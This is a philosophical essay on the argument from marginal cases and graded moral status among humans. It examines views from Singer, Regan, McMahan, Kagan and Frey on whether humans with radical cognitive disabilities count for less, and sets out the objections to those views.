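# Graded moral worth among humans as an answer to the argument from marginal cases

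## The argument from marginal cases and the ways to answer it

The argument from marginal cases concerns whether every human matters morally more than any animal. People who think so usually point to something humans can do, such as reason, talk, plan ahead or tell right from wrong. But some humans cannot do these things, or can do them no better than a chimpanzee or a dog. According to the argument, then, no capacity that all humans have and all animals lack can justify ranking every human above every animal.

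Most philosophers who use the argument want better treatment for animals. A few instead use it to support the graded view, which holds that some humans have lower moral status than normal adults, or lives of less value, and that other people may owe those humans less protection. Few of the philosophers involved set out to write about disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes the dispute over these humans as "a kind of philosophical blowback" from arguments about animals and abortion.

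### Three claims that cannot all be true

Moral status is, roughly, how much a being counts morally. Many people believe three things about it:

1. Every human has higher moral status than any animal.
2. A being's moral status depends on its own mental capacities and on nothing else.
3. Some humans have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. If capacity determines moral status, and a certain human has no more capacity than a certain chimpanzee, then that human cannot have a higher status than the chimpanzee.

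Ordinary practice reflects the first claim. Most people accept painful and even lethal research on primates if it could greatly benefit human health. Humans who cannot consent because of a cognitive disability get far stronger protection. Scientists may enrol them in a potentially harmful study only if the study is likely to benefit them, the risk of harm is negligible and their legal representatives agree. These conditions apply even to a human who understands no more of the study than a primate does.

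The second claim seems just as natural, at least when people aren't thinking about disability. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009), Jeff McMahan describes asking classes of students why it would be worse to kill someone in the room than to kill a squirrel outside the window. They cite capacities such as self-consciousness, free will, language and the ability to plan. He cannot recall any student answering "because we are members of the human species" or mentioning immortal souls.

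The third claim is factual, and not everyone accepts it. But philosophers who do accept it can have trouble reconciling their moral beliefs with their theories. In *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status of those with Profound Intellectual Disability*, Curtis and Vehmas (2016) hold that all humans have equal moral status, higher than that of any animal, but admit that the most satisfying theory of moral status they know entails that this view is false.

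### Where the argument came from

The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics, in *The argument from species overlap*, traces the reasoning to Porphyry in the third century and, much later, to Jeremy Bentham, who remarked that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. It became a standard topic in academic philosophy in the 1970s, mainly through Peter Singer and Tom Regan.

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, starts with equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so equality cannot mean that everyone has the same abilities. It also cannot rest on the races and sexes having the same spread of abilities, because that would not rule out putting the interests of people with IQs above 100 ahead of everyone else's. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat others, which requires giving similar interests the same weight,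 whoever has them. To have interests, a being needs only to be able to suffer or enjoy things, not to be highly intelligent.

Once equality takes that form, it is hard to see why it should apply only to humans. Singer calls people speciesists if they let the interests of their own species override the greater interests of another. Here, speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. The word comes from the animal advocate Richard Ryder, according to Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*.

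Singer then asks whether people who experiment on animals would use an orphaned human infant instead if that were the only way to save many lives. If they would not, Singer calls their readiness to use animals simple discrimination, because adult apes, cats and mice are more aware of what is happening to them than an infant is and, as far as anyone can tell, feel pain at least as keenly. Francis and Norman's early reply, *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* (1978), quotes Singer on the general difficulty, which is that any set of characteristics basic enough to cover all humans "will not be possessed only by humans".

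Regan (1975), in *The Moral Basis of Vegetarianism*, asks what could give all humans an equal right to be spared undeserved pain. It cannot be reason or free choice, since some humans have neither. The most plausible ground Regan can find is that humans have interests and that it is unjust to hurt the innocent, and this covers animals as well. So if all humans have the right equally, animals have it too. Regan does not claim that this reasoning proves that either humans or animals have the right.

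Neither philosopher wanted to lower anyone's moral status. In 1974, Singer wrote of extending to other species the equality that most people already grant to humans, and later, in The New York Review of Books, described the essential aim of that early work as showing that animals are an oppressed group. But Singer's views on human equality changed, and the abstract of *Speciesism and moral status* (2009) recommends replacing the belief in the equal value of human life with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

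The argument's name is still in use despite objections. Animal Ethics credits the name to Jan Narveson, a critic of animal rights, in 1977, and prefers "the argument from species overlap", because the humans in question are fully human and are not rare. Rivera (2025) objects to the thinking behind the name as well, arguing that these humans look marginal only because someone has first ranked people by cognitive ability and then described disabled people by what they lack, which treats disability as a misfortune from the start.

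### Standing, status and full status

A being has moral standing if it counts morally for its own sake, to any degree. In Singer's example, a stone has no standing because kicking it down the road cannot affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Moral rules can also protect a being that has no standing. Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong, but only because it leads to cruelty to people, so on his view animals have no standing.

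Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with standing counts. Full moral status is the status people generally give to adults without cognitive disabilities, whether or not a higher status is possible. It is close to what "personhood" means in debates about abortion or great apes. It comes with a set of rights, but theories disagree about which ones. For example, they disagree about whether anyone may use a being with full status as a mere means in certain emergencies.

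These distinctions matter because the argument has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version, found in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, concerns standing. If people may deny animals any direct moral claim, they may also deny it to humans with similar capacities. They may not deny it to those humans, so they may not deny it to animals. Few want to answer this by denying that those humans have a direct moral claim, since an infant with a severe cognitive disability can plainly feel pain. The stronger version concerns rank. Someone can agree that all these beings count morally and still hold that they count for less than a normal adult, which is roughly what defenders of the graded view believe.

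### Three ways out

Singer and Regan give up the first claim by raising the moral status of animals. They still hold that an individual's own capacities matter, but they choose capacities so basic that many animals share them.

It is doubtful that raising the moral status of animals alone can do this. In earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, McMahan considers an anencephalic infant, born without the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible. If killing this infant is as seriously wrong as most people believe, and capacities determine moral status, then it must also be seriously wrong to kill an animal that could never be conscious. McMahan finds that unacceptable, and proposes instead that the two sets of beliefs meet somewhere in between, with beliefs about animals changing more than beliefs about humans.

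Raising the moral status of animals by giving like interests equal weight does not by itself secure the equality of humans, because it protects two beings equally only if their interests are alike. If a human with a radical cognitive disability has a weaker interest in going on living than other humans do, a theory that gives everyone the same status may still permit unequal treatment.

A second answer is to reject the claim that moral status depends on individual capacities. Perhaps humans have full status because they belong to a species whose nature is rational, or because members of a species owe one another special loyalty. Such accounts give every human the same status, but their defenders have to explain why belonging to a group should matter so much, and why their explanation is not a form of speciesism.

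The graded view is the third answer. Like Singer and Regan, its defenders give up the first claim, but they do so by accepting that some humans rank lower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites R. G. Frey, and Francis and Norman, for a version that first sets aside infants, who will become rational, and old people who once were. Very few humans remain, and it may then seem less shocking to say that they lack the status others have. Francis and Norman fit awkwardly here, since they also looked for a more inclusive test, the capacity for minimal communication with other humans. Other philosophers concede the lower status in theory but offer practical reasons for treating everyone as equal.

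### Biting the bullet

Biting the bullet means accepting an unwelcome conclusion in order to keep a premise it follows from. Logic alone cannot rule this out. Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, shows why with the story of Fred, who tortures puppies because their brains yield a hormone he needs in order to taste chocolate. Norcross argues that if it is wrong to torture puppies for the pleasure of eating, it is wrong to support factory farming. Torturing the puppies is wrong, so supporting factory farming is too. But a reader who is certain that factory farming is fine can use the same conditional to conclude that Fred did nothing wrong. Both inferences are valid and differ only in which belief the reader keeps.

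The argument from marginal cases holds that if animals have weak moral claims because of their limited capacities, then humans with the same capacities also have weak claims. Singer and Regan expect readers to reject the claim about humans, and therefore the claim about animals, but a defender of the graded view accepts both. So the argument has force only against someone who won't accept that some humans have weaker claims. Regan's version is conditional on all humans having the relevant right equally, so it doesn't challenge someone who denies this.

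The argument persuades as many people as it does because the alternative, accepting that some humans may be treated as we treat animals, is so unpleasant. Regan imagines farms where humans with severe cognitive disabilities live in crowded stalls until they reach a certain weight, when their owners sell them for slaughter. Regan expects readers to condemn the practice even if the diners' pleasure slightly exceeded the victims' pain, and surely they would. But a person can accept part of this alternative without accepting all of it. They might think, for example, that such a human's death matters less but that the human's pain matters just as much. Norcross knows of no philosopher who advocates using such humans for food, and mentions only that Frey has made some suggestive remarks about using them in experiments.

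### Whom the debate concerns

The debate is about humans with radical cognitive disabilities, which prevent the development of capacities often said to ground full moral status, such as self-consciousness and practical reason (the ability to govern one's actions by reasoning about what to do). Philosophers stipulate this group, asking what would follow if a human had such limits without assuming that any particular person does. The group need not match the people whom intelligence tests place in the "severe" or "profound" range, and it excludes people with mild or moderate cognitive disabilities, whose full moral status few contemporary philosophers would deny.

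McMahan's own definition of the group is narrow. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who defends the full status of all humans, has pointed out that some people with severe cognitive limitations clearly appreciate music. McMahan replies that if no animal can do that, those people may fall outside the definition, though it remains a question whether appreciating music affects moral status. Kittay and other disability scholars also object that readers will apply these terms to actual people whatever the philosopher stipulates. That seems right, and it is more worrying because it is hard to judge what a person with few means of expression can think and feel.

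Infants raise a separate question because they have potential. An infant may be less capable than a dog today but much more capable in five years. Singer doubts that this answers the argument, since a fetus has the same potential, and perhaps an egg and sperm together do too. Anyone who relies on potential would then have to oppose abortion and maybe even contraception. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the mere potential for an attribute does not entitle anyone to be treated as if they already had it. An appeal to potential also does not obviously cover humans who never had it.

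People with dementia once had the capacities in question, and their carers may still have some obligation to respect the wishes and plans they had then. Philosophers ask whether moral status can outlast the capacities it was based on, and how much say the earlier self should have over the later one. McMahan therefore excludes from the cases he considers anyone who has had higher capacities or has the potential for them, and the debate centres on disabilities that are congenital or begin very early.

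### Do such humans exist?

Kittay questions whether anyone can say with certainty that a particular human has the cognitive capacities of an animal. Her doubt concerns what the claim means as well as the evidence for it. When asked whether there are humans with the cognition of a nonhuman animal, she answers, "I do not know what that means," in a passage that McMahan quotes.

McMahan tries to supply a meaning. The human brain develops gradually, from having no psychological capacity to having that of a child who is more intelligent than any other primate, and it passes through the levels in between. A conscious fetus at seven months has no self-consciousness, no understanding of words or signs, no social life and no ability to reason about means and ends, whereas an adult chimpanzee has some of each. If a genetic defect or an injury stops the fetus's brain from developing further, the body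 may grow to adulthood, but the mind will stay roughly where it was, below the level of some animals. Since development can stop in this way, McMahan thinks it reasonable to believe that such humans exist.

This is a good reply to the charge that the comparison makes no sense. Minds differ along many dimensions, and McMahan grants that perhaps no human mind is exactly like any animal's. But if one mind is lower than another on every dimension that matters, we can rank them without a common scale. A critic would have to name some capacity that the fetus has and the chimpanzee lacks, and explain why it bears on moral status. The comparison is much less clear for a human who does worse than a chimpanzee in some ways and better in others, and Kittay's doubt keeps much of its force there.

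The argument makes it likely that some such humans exist, but leaves great uncertainty about whether any given person is one of them. Their existence is enough for the third claim, so denying that claim is not a promising way to resolve the conflict.

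## What it can mean to say that humans differ in moral worth

If some humans have minds no more developed than an animal's, a defender of the graded view still has to explain in what way those humans count for less. "Lower moral worth" can mean at least four things, and people often slide from one to another:

- The person's life contains less that is good for them.
- The person has weaker interests, above all a weaker interest in going on living.
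- The person's interests count for less than the same interests would in someone else.
- The person has fewer rights, or rights that others may override more easily.

Someone can think that a person's life is going badly, or that the person would lose little by dying, and still believe that the person has full moral status. Only claims about how much a person's interests count, or what rights the person has, are about moral status itself.

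### One example, four claims

Ada and Ben are both forty and can expect to live to eighty. Ada has ordinary mental capacities and Ben has a radical cognitive disability. Nobody can measure precisely how much good a life contains, and it is an open question whether a life like Ben's contains less than others, but invented numbers make the claims easier to tell apart.

Suppose that Ada and Ben each have 40 years left to live, and that each year will bring Ada 10 units of good and Ben 5, for totals of 400 and 200. These totals describe how well their lives will go, but they don't by themselves settle how anyone should treat them. People who give priority to the worse off would see the difference as a reason to help Ben first.

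To get from there to the interest in survival, we must also assume that death is bad for someone to the extent that it takes good things from them. On that assumption, Ada's interest in survival has a strength of 400 and Ben's a strength of 200. But other things may also affect how much a person has at stake. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, think that death normally harms a person more than a cat partly because the person has deeper psychological connections to their future. If Ben's connections were weak enough to halve his stake, his interest in survival would be 200 even if his life were as good as Ada's. So a person can have a weaker interest in survival than someone else without having a worse life. It is also possible to have a worse life without having a weaker interest in survival, since someone whose past was terrible may have a very good future.

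None of this applies to pain. If Ada and Ben each break a leg and suffer 10 units of pain, they have equally strong interests in avoiding that pain.

If the same interest counts for less when Ben has it, his pain counts for less too. Sebo's 2019 review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, describes a simple formula that multiplies a being's welfare by its status. If Ada has a status of 1 and Ben has a status of 0.5, his broken leg counts as 5 and hers as 10, although they hurt equally. His death counts as 100 and hers as 400, so his death now matters a quarter as much as hers instead of half as much.

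Sebo objects to weighting twice in this way. If a human has more at stake than a mouse, that may be a reason to favour the human, but Sebo sees no reason to give that stake extra weight as well. The objection is strongest when the same capacities explain both the larger stake and the higher status, and weaker if status depends on something else, such as the ability to set and pursue goals.

People who differ in moral worth may also differ in the strength of their rights. In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) takes a rule from Kagan's book that forbids inflicting a harm of size h unless it produces a benefit of at least m times h, where m rises with the victim's status. Suppose m is 100 for Ada and 5 for Ben. Causing Ada 10 units of pain then requires a benefit of at least 1,000 units, but causing Ben the same pain requires only 50. If an experiment would cause its subject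 10 units of pain and bring other people 300 units of benefit, the rule permits using Ben but not Ada, even if his pain is just as bad as hers.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good still to come | 400 | 200 |
| Strength of the interest in survival | 400 | 200 |
| Weight of a pain of 10, with status 1 and 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Weight of death, with status 1 and 0.5 | 400 | 100 |
| Benefit that justifies a pain of 10, with m = 100 and m = 5 | 1,000 | 50 |

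Lower weight and weaker rights are independent of each other. A philosopher who believes in rights can hold that Ben's pain matters as much as Ada's, but that people need less justification for causing it. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, can give Ben's pain less weight without believing in rights. Weight and rights can also combine. If Ada and Ben both have an m of 100 but Ben's pain counts as only 5, the benefit that would justify hurting him falls from 1,000 to 500.

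A weaker interest in survival does not entail a weaker right to life either. Many people think that killing an old person is as wrong as killing a young one, although the young person loses far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* discusses this belief, which McMahan has examined, as the equal wrongness thesis. According to this thesis, all beings with full moral status have the same right not to be killed, however much they would lose by dying. Ben would then have the same right as Ada, but only if he has full moral status.

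A being can have fewer rights without having a lower moral status. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, considers the possibility that only children have a right to unstructured play and only adults have a right to self-determination. Children and adults might still have equal status. Similarly, if Ben had no right to vote because he could not understand an election, that would not show that he has a lower status.

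### Unitarianism and hierarchy

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book, Kagan names the two main positions on moral status. Unitarianism holds that all beings with moral standing have the same status, so similar interests count equally. Hierarchy holds that some beings have higher status than others, so similar interests may count differently. A hierarchical view may also give beings with higher status stronger rights, or rights that others lack. Neither term covers the view that animals have no moral standing.

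Unitarians can hold different moral theories. A unitarian utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasures and pains on the same scale, while a unitarian who believes in rights gives animals the same basic rights as people. Kagan instead defends a hierarchy with a handful of levels, and he places at least some humans with radical cognitive disabilities on a lower one. McMahan and Singer focus more on killing and how much a being loses by dying, and Frey focuses more on how much good a life contains.

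It is hard to test whether the same interest can count for less in a being of lower status. Kagan thinks it more important to relieve a human's toothache than an equally painful toothache in a mouse. Lloyd agrees, but points out that a toothache also stops the human from working, learning and enjoying friendships, so the human has more to lose. A better test is a human and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular, feel the same brief pain and forget it at once. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally. This counts against a hierarchy that discounts every harm at the same rate, but not against every hierarchy, because status might make little difference to small harms and a lot to large ones.

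### Whether status adds anything to interests

Harman (2003), in *The Potentiality Problem*, argues that there are no degrees of moral status. Harman begins with the common belief that a baby's death matters more than a cat's. Someone who accepts degrees of status could explain this by giving babies a higher status than cats. If each death is a harm of 5, and babies have a status of 2 and cats a status of 1, then the reason not to kill the baby has a strength of 10 and the reason not to kill the cat has a strength of 5.

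But this treats similar harms as equal harms. In dying, the baby loses the chance to live as an adult person, while the cat loses only the chance to live as a cat. If the baby's death is a harm of 10 and the cat's a harm of 5, the reasons against them still have strengths of 10 and 5 when both have a status of 1. On Harman's view, a being therefore either has moral status or lacks it, and among beings that have it, one harm matters more than another only if it is worse for its victim. Sometimes the animal has more to lose. Depriving a newborn kitten of cat's milk seriously harms it, whereas a baby may not be harmed at all by going without.

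This removes one common reason for believing in degrees of status, but it is less successful with rights. Many people think it wrong to kill one healthy human for organs that would save five others, but acceptable to kill one healthy rabbit to save five rabbits. Lloyd, a unitarian, takes this example from Kagan and concedes that people's intuitions support unequal rights better than unequal weight. The greater harm of a human death cannot explain the difference, because in each case one death prevents five of the same kind. Someone who shares both intuitions must either accept that humans and rabbits differ in their rights or find a reason to distrust one of the intuitions. Lloyd suggests that people empathise less with animals, partly because society uses them so widely.

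### Equal status without equal protection

Harman's argument is about babies and cats, but its principle applies to any two humans, so Ada and Ben could have the same status even if Ada is better protected from being killed. A unitarian utilitarian could allow killing Ben for any benefit above 200, but killing Ada only for a benefit above 400.

Adding equal rights does not necessarily help. Suppose that m is 100 for everyone. Causing Ada or Ben a pain of 10 now requires a benefit of 1,000, so unitarianism gives them equal protection from pain. But killing Ada would require a benefit of 40,000 and killing Ben only 20,000. Ben still gets half as much protection from being killed, because the rule multiplies the harm and killing him does less harm.

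DeGrazia and Millum face a version of this problem. They give equal weight to the comparable interests of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and they use the argument from marginal cases against hierarchy. Their example is a man whose cognitive disability permanently prevents him from becoming a person, by which they mean someone who understands their life as something like a story that extends over time. On their own view, his suffering gets full weight.

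But DeGrazia and Millum also think that equal consideration alone lets people sacrifice one individual for a greater gain to others, and that rights prevent this. They base rights on being a person, and give weaker rights to beings with some lesser awareness of themselves over time. A man with neither would have no rights on this basis, and equal consideration alone would not protect him from being killed for the greater benefit of others. They want to give rights to some humans who are not persons, but they need separate grounds for doing so.

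A unitarian could instead give every sentient being the same right to life, regardless of how much it has to lose. Ada, Ben and a rat would then have equal protection. DeGrazia and Millum reject this because it would forbid parents to kill rodents that are likely to carry disease into their home, even after every gentler method had failed. Many unitarians would agree. Those who do must either find another reason to protect humans equally or accept that some humans have less protection from killing than others.

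### Scales, tiers and thresholds

People who accept degrees of status also disagree about how status depends on capacity. DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) presents two models. On the sliding-scale model, status rises with a being's morally relevant capacities. On the two-tier model, persons have full status and all other sentient beings have the same lower status.

Suppose four individuals score 90, 80, 30 and 10 on some measure of the relevant capacities. On a continuous scale, all four have different statuses, and the gap between 90 and 80 may matter as much as the gap between 40 and 30. With three tiers that begin at 0, 20 and 60, the individuals at 90 and 80 are equals, the one at 30 ranks below them, and the one at 10 ranks lowest. With a single threshold for having any status, everyone above it counts equally. If that threshold is 5, all four are equals, as a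 unitarian might say. If it is 60, the individuals at 30 and 10 have no status. The two-tier model may also draw its line at 60, but it gives those below the line some status.

Within a tier, status is a range property, meaning that everyone above some threshold has it equally, however far above the threshold they are. John Rawls gives the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it whatever their distance from the edge. Timmer points out that a range property need not mark the highest tier, so humans with radical cognitive disabilities could all be equals and still rank below other humans. Unlike a continuous scale, tiers can avoid ranking ordinary adults against one another, but they make it harder to explain why a small difference in capacity should matter so much at the threshold.

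Timmer distinguishes two ways in which beings can differ in moral status. They can differ in how strong the reasons are to protect their rights and interests, and in which rights and interests qualify for protection. If one being ranks higher than another in one respect but lower in the other, there may be no answer to which has the higher status overall.

The strength of the reasons can differ in several ways too. A stronger claim might usually win but lose when enough is at stake on the other side, as Ada's does when the benefit reaches 1,000. It might always win, so that no benefit to beings of lower status could justify hurting her. Or it might exclude some considerations, so that the general good doesn't count as a reason to override her rights. A defender of the graded view who says only that Ben has a "lower status" hasn't specified which of these protections he lacks.

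### Whether to keep the term

In *The Status of Moral Status*, Sachs (2011) argues that philosophers should stop using the term "moral status". A being's moral status might be nothing more than the other facts about it, or it might be a further fact, or people who talk about it might only be expressing an attitude. Sachs argues that, on each interpretation, other words could convey the same thing more clearly.

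DeGrazia, for example, has changed the meaning of "moral status" while making much the same judgement about death. In *Response* (1991), DeGrazia held that humans generally have more at stake than animals in staying alive, counted this as a difference in moral status, and concluded that equal consideration does not require equal status. Thirty years later, DeGrazia and Millum still think that humans generally lose more by dying than cats do, but they deny that this gives humans a higher status.

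DeGrazia and Millum acknowledge that they could do without the term "moral status". For them, saying that a dog has moral status means that it has interests and that people have obligations, based on those interests, about how to treat it. They don't regard status as a real property of the dog. They keep the term because it is shorter and conveys that a being matters in itself, not only for its usefulness to others.

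According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anita Silvers, a philosopher of disability, makes the more political objection that theories of status overlook gradations in people's abilities and their potential to develop them. She thinks these theories therefore exclude people without good reason. She would start from a theory of justice that brings as many beings as possible into social cooperation, without first deciding what they are capable of.

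In *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, Allegri (2021) calls the difference between unitarianism and hierarchy very subtle and plays down its practical relevance. This is plausible for much of the debate about animals, since Kagan condemns their present treatment as strongly as any unitarian does. It is less plausible in Ben's case, where whether the experimenter may use him for a benefit of 300 depends on which set of numbers we use.

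Sachs is right that the word hides differences that plainer language would expose. But a philosopher who stopped using it would still have to decide whether Ben's broken leg matters as much as Ada's, and how large a benefit could justify breaking Ben's leg.

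## Frey: lives of unequal value and experiments on humans

R. G. Frey, a utilitarian philosopher who defended some medical research on animals, thought that researchers could be justified in using some humans like Ben. He did not welcome this conclusion, but he thought medicine would lose too much by giving up animal research, and he could find no defence of it that also protected every human.

Frey (1983), in *Vivisection, morals and medicine*, set out the choice for anyone who believes that the benefits can justify painful experiments on animals. Such a person can do one of three things:

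- Explain why researchers may never perform these experiments on a human, however low that human's quality of life, when they may perform them on animals.
- Accept that a large enough benefit can justify some painful experiments on humans whose quality of life is low enough.
- Give up the original belief and oppose painful experiments on animals.

Most people would like to explain why humans are different from animals, but Frey could find no explanation that covered all humans. The journal printed his article with replies from a pharmacologist and from the philosopher T. L. Sprigge, who opposed animal experiments, and Frey answered both.

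Frey also had a scientific reason for considering human subjects. Researchers usually experiment on animals to help people, and results from animals may not carry over. Nelson (1988), in *Animals, handicapped children and the tragedy of marginal cases*, quotes this passage and finds Frey's conclusion "surprisingly difficult to resist". Speaking of Research, a group that supports animal research, disputes the science in *Objections to the Marginal Case Argument* (2012). It argues that patients with existing conditions have such varied abnormalities that properly controlled studies on them would be extremely difficult to run. That may well be true of most studies, but it would not protect these humans from a study for which they were good subjects.

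### The argument from quality of life

Frey gave a fuller version of his argument five years later. Between the Species (1988), a journal of animal ethics, published it with a comment by Singer. The argument of Frey (1988), in *Moral Standing, The Value of Lives, and Speciesism*, goes roughly as follows:

1. The value of a life depends on its quality.
2. The quality of a life depends on how rich it is.
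3. How rich a life is depends on the individual's capacity for enrichment, which includes the range and kinds of experience open to them.
4. Some healthy animals have a greater capacity for enrichment than some humans, so their lives have more value.
5. Nothing else gives every human life more value than every animal life.
6. So anyone who justifies experiments on animals by the lower value of their lives must be ready to use some humans too.

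The first three steps also explain why Frey thinks the lives of ordinary adults usually have more value than those of animals. A dog can enjoy food, play and company, but an ordinary adult can also decide what sort of life to lead and take satisfaction in having led it. Autonomy is therefore central to Frey's account, but important enough interests of others can outweigh those of an autonomous person, and a being without autonomy still matters.

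Some of the people in Frey's examples for the fourth step would fall outside the group that most of this debate is about. He mentions anencephalic infants and people in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease, and says that chimpanzees are better able to direct their lives than people with advanced dementia.

Frey defends the fifth step at length in a later chapter, *Ethics, Animals, and Scientific Inquiry*, in a collection with an introduction by Gluck and DiPasquale. He thinks the only characteristic that clearly belongs to all humans and no animals is having human parents. Parents may be upset if researchers harm their child, but having human parents does not determine how much the child can feel or do. Religious people can say that all human lives are equal in the eyes of God, but Frey thinks a secular society can no longer take this as common ground. Regan's secular substitute is that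 all human lives have equal inherent worth whatever their quality. Frey complains that Regan neither argues for this nor makes clear what inherent worth is.

Frey agrees that people may prefer other humans out of loyalty to their species, but he doubts that morality requires it. He asks whether someone would do wrong by saving a faithful cat instead of a human stranger. Many readers will think so. He then supposes that the stranger has a very low quality of life and not long to live, or is an anencephalic infant. These cases make the appeal to species loyalty look less compelling, but they don't refute it. Frey finds fault with each justification he knows of, which leaves open whether there is a better one.

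If Frey is right, the argument from marginal cases fails as a defence of animals. That defence relies on the refusal to experiment on humans with radical cognitive disabilities, and Frey thinks this refusal needs the support of a belief that all human lives have equal value. Someone who denies that belief can consistently allow experiments on animals and on some humans. Frey thinks it is still inconsistent to allow experiments on animals because their lives have little value while protecting every human whose life is no more valuable.

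### Frey's qualifications

Frey thinks a being belongs to the moral community if it has experiences that can make its life go well or badly, whether or not it has rights or can act morally. Animals such as rodents and rabbits therefore belong, as does any human who has experiences, including one with radical cognitive disabilities.

Frey agrees with Singer that pain matters in the same way whoever feels it. In *Animals* (2003), he imagines a child burning a hamster alive, and finds it almost perverse to deny that the hamster's suffering is an essential part of what makes this wrong. Because animals matter for their own sake, Frey thinks that researchers have to justify any use of them, even if it is painless, and that there should be a presumption against it.

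He also allows that effects on other people may rule out using humans. Families would be distressed, and many people would be outraged to see researchers use those least able to protect themselves. But these effects protect such humans only as long as other people object. Frey says that such side effects tend to disappear once scientists explain the reasons for their work. If they did, he sees nothing in this reasoning that would make it wrong to use some humans as researchers now use animals. Other philosophers have broader fears about abuse, which do not depend on public outrage.

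The argument requires people to choose between accepting experiments on humans and opposing experiments on animals, so it does not require anyone to support experiments on humans. Frey thinks that those who cannot accept such experiments have a stronger reason to oppose experiments on animals than they may have realised.

### How the position developed

Frey held this view for more than twenty years. In *Medicine, Animal Experimentation, and the Moral Problem of Unfortunate Humans* (1996), he applied it to transplants from animals to people and to genetically engineering animals for gene therapy research. In a footnote, he says that his view of the value of life is compatible with his utilitarianism but does not follow from it. So another philosopher could accept Frey's ranking of lives and still deny that researchers may sacrifice one life to benefit others.

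The same paper mentions that the American Medical Association had approved using anencephalic infants as organ donors but suspended its approval in January 1996. It did so partly because some people wanted to argue that nobody had shown these infants, who are born with a brain stem, to be legally dead. The case is less extreme than the experiments Frey has in mind, because humans with radical cognitive disabilities can usually feel pain and enjoy things.

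In 1983, Frey said that a benefit that makes painful experiments on animals permissible makes them equally permissible on humans. Frey (1997) went further in *Moral community and animal research in medicine*, saying that consistency requires researchers to choose humans with a low quality of life over animals with a higher one. He also thought that appeals to moral rights lead to deadlock, and that how we treat humans and animals should depend partly on the value of their lives.

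By 2003 Frey was describing the comparative value of human and animal life as the ultimate issue in the dispute over animal experiments. Two years later he defended this focus against Thomas (2005), in *Laboratory animals and the art of empathy*. Thomas also demands consistency but draws the opposite conclusion. Thomas argues that because we condemn experiments on people without their consent, and animals suffer just as people do, an experiment that causes severe suffering to an animal is as immoral as one that does so to a person. Frey (2005), in *Pain, vivisection, and the value of life*, replied that pain alone does not settle the issue, because two subjects who suffer equally in an experiment may still lose very different amounts of value if it kills them.

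### From the value of a life to its use

Even if Frey is right that Ben's life has less value than Ada's, we can conclude that someone may use Ben in an experiment only if we add a premise about when people may sacrifice one individual for the good of others.

The simplest such premise is that they may do so whenever the expected benefit is greater than the loss. Suppose an experiment kills its subject painlessly and will bring patients 1,000 units of good if the result holds for them. Ada would lose 400 units by dying and Ben 200, as before, while a chimpanzee would lose 250 and a rat 5. If the result has a one in four chance of holding whichever subject the researchers use, the expected benefit is always 250. If using a human raises that chance to one in two, the expected benefit rises to 500.

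| Subject | Loss from death | Net gain if all subjects are equally informative | Net gain if humans are twice as informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 400 | −150 | 100 |
| Ben | 200 | 50 | 300 |
| Chimpanzee | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Rat | 5 | 245 | 245 |

If all the subjects are equally informative, the researchers should use the rat. If no rat will do, they should use Ben rather than the chimpanzee. If humans are twice as informative, Ben becomes the best subject of all, although his life has far more value than the rat's. But if public outrage at using Ben caused distress worth more than 55 units, the rat would again be the better choice.

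But when humans are more informative, killing Ada also produces a net gain, and a larger one than killing the chimpanzee, so the high value of her life does not protect her. The danger to both her and Ben comes from the rule that allows killing whenever the gain exceeds the loss. The lower value of Ben's life only means that a smaller gain is enough to allow killing him.

Most people would protect Ada by giving her a right that such gains cannot override. They would then have to explain why Ben lacks this right. The equal wrongness thesis holds that the right does not depend on how much someone would lose by dying. If that is true, the lower value of Ben's life does not obviously explain why he lacks it.

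Frey can reply that his argument is conditional. He is addressing people who already think it permissible to kill animals for research because animal lives have less value, and he asks only that they apply the same reasoning to humans.

Someone who defends animal research on the ground that animals' lives have lower value might protest that humans are just different, but Frey asks what the difference is. His argument is a strong challenge to people who hold this view. It has much less force against someone who defends animal research on other grounds, or who never accepted that lower value makes a being available for use.

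There are reasons not to accept it even for animals. In *Util-izing Animals*, LaFollette and Shanks assume for the sake of argument that animals have considerably less moral worth than humans, though more than a negligible amount. They argue that granting animals even this much worth leads to powerful objections to animal experiments. If so, a human whose life had less value than Ada's could still have a strong claim against being a research subject.

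Nikola Biller-Andorno, a physician and ethicist, objects to the step itself in the same collection as Frey's later chapter. As Biller-Andorno reads him, Frey gives "a utilitarian answer to a Kantian question". The question is what could justify using a being merely as a means to someone else's ends, and Frey's answer is that using those whose lives have the lowest quality is easiest to justify. A Kantian would reply that putting a price on a being already treats it as a thing to be used. Biller-Andorno adds that Frey's answer is unjust because it further burdens people who have already lost a great deal, when others ought to compensate them with special care.

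Frey's view of pain also does not fully support his conclusion about painful experiments. If pain matters equally whoever feels it, the lower value of Ben's life does not make his pain easier to justify. So the ranking of lives matters mainly for experiments that kill or permanently damage their subjects.

### Whether a less rich life has less value

To show that human lives differ in quality, Frey points to people in the final stages of pancreatic cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body. Some people with such illnesses want their lives to end. But their lives are so bad mostly because of suffering and loss, and many of them can still think and plan as well as ever. These examples show that a life can go badly, but not that a limited capacity for enrichment makes it go badly. A human with a radical cognitive disability may be contented.

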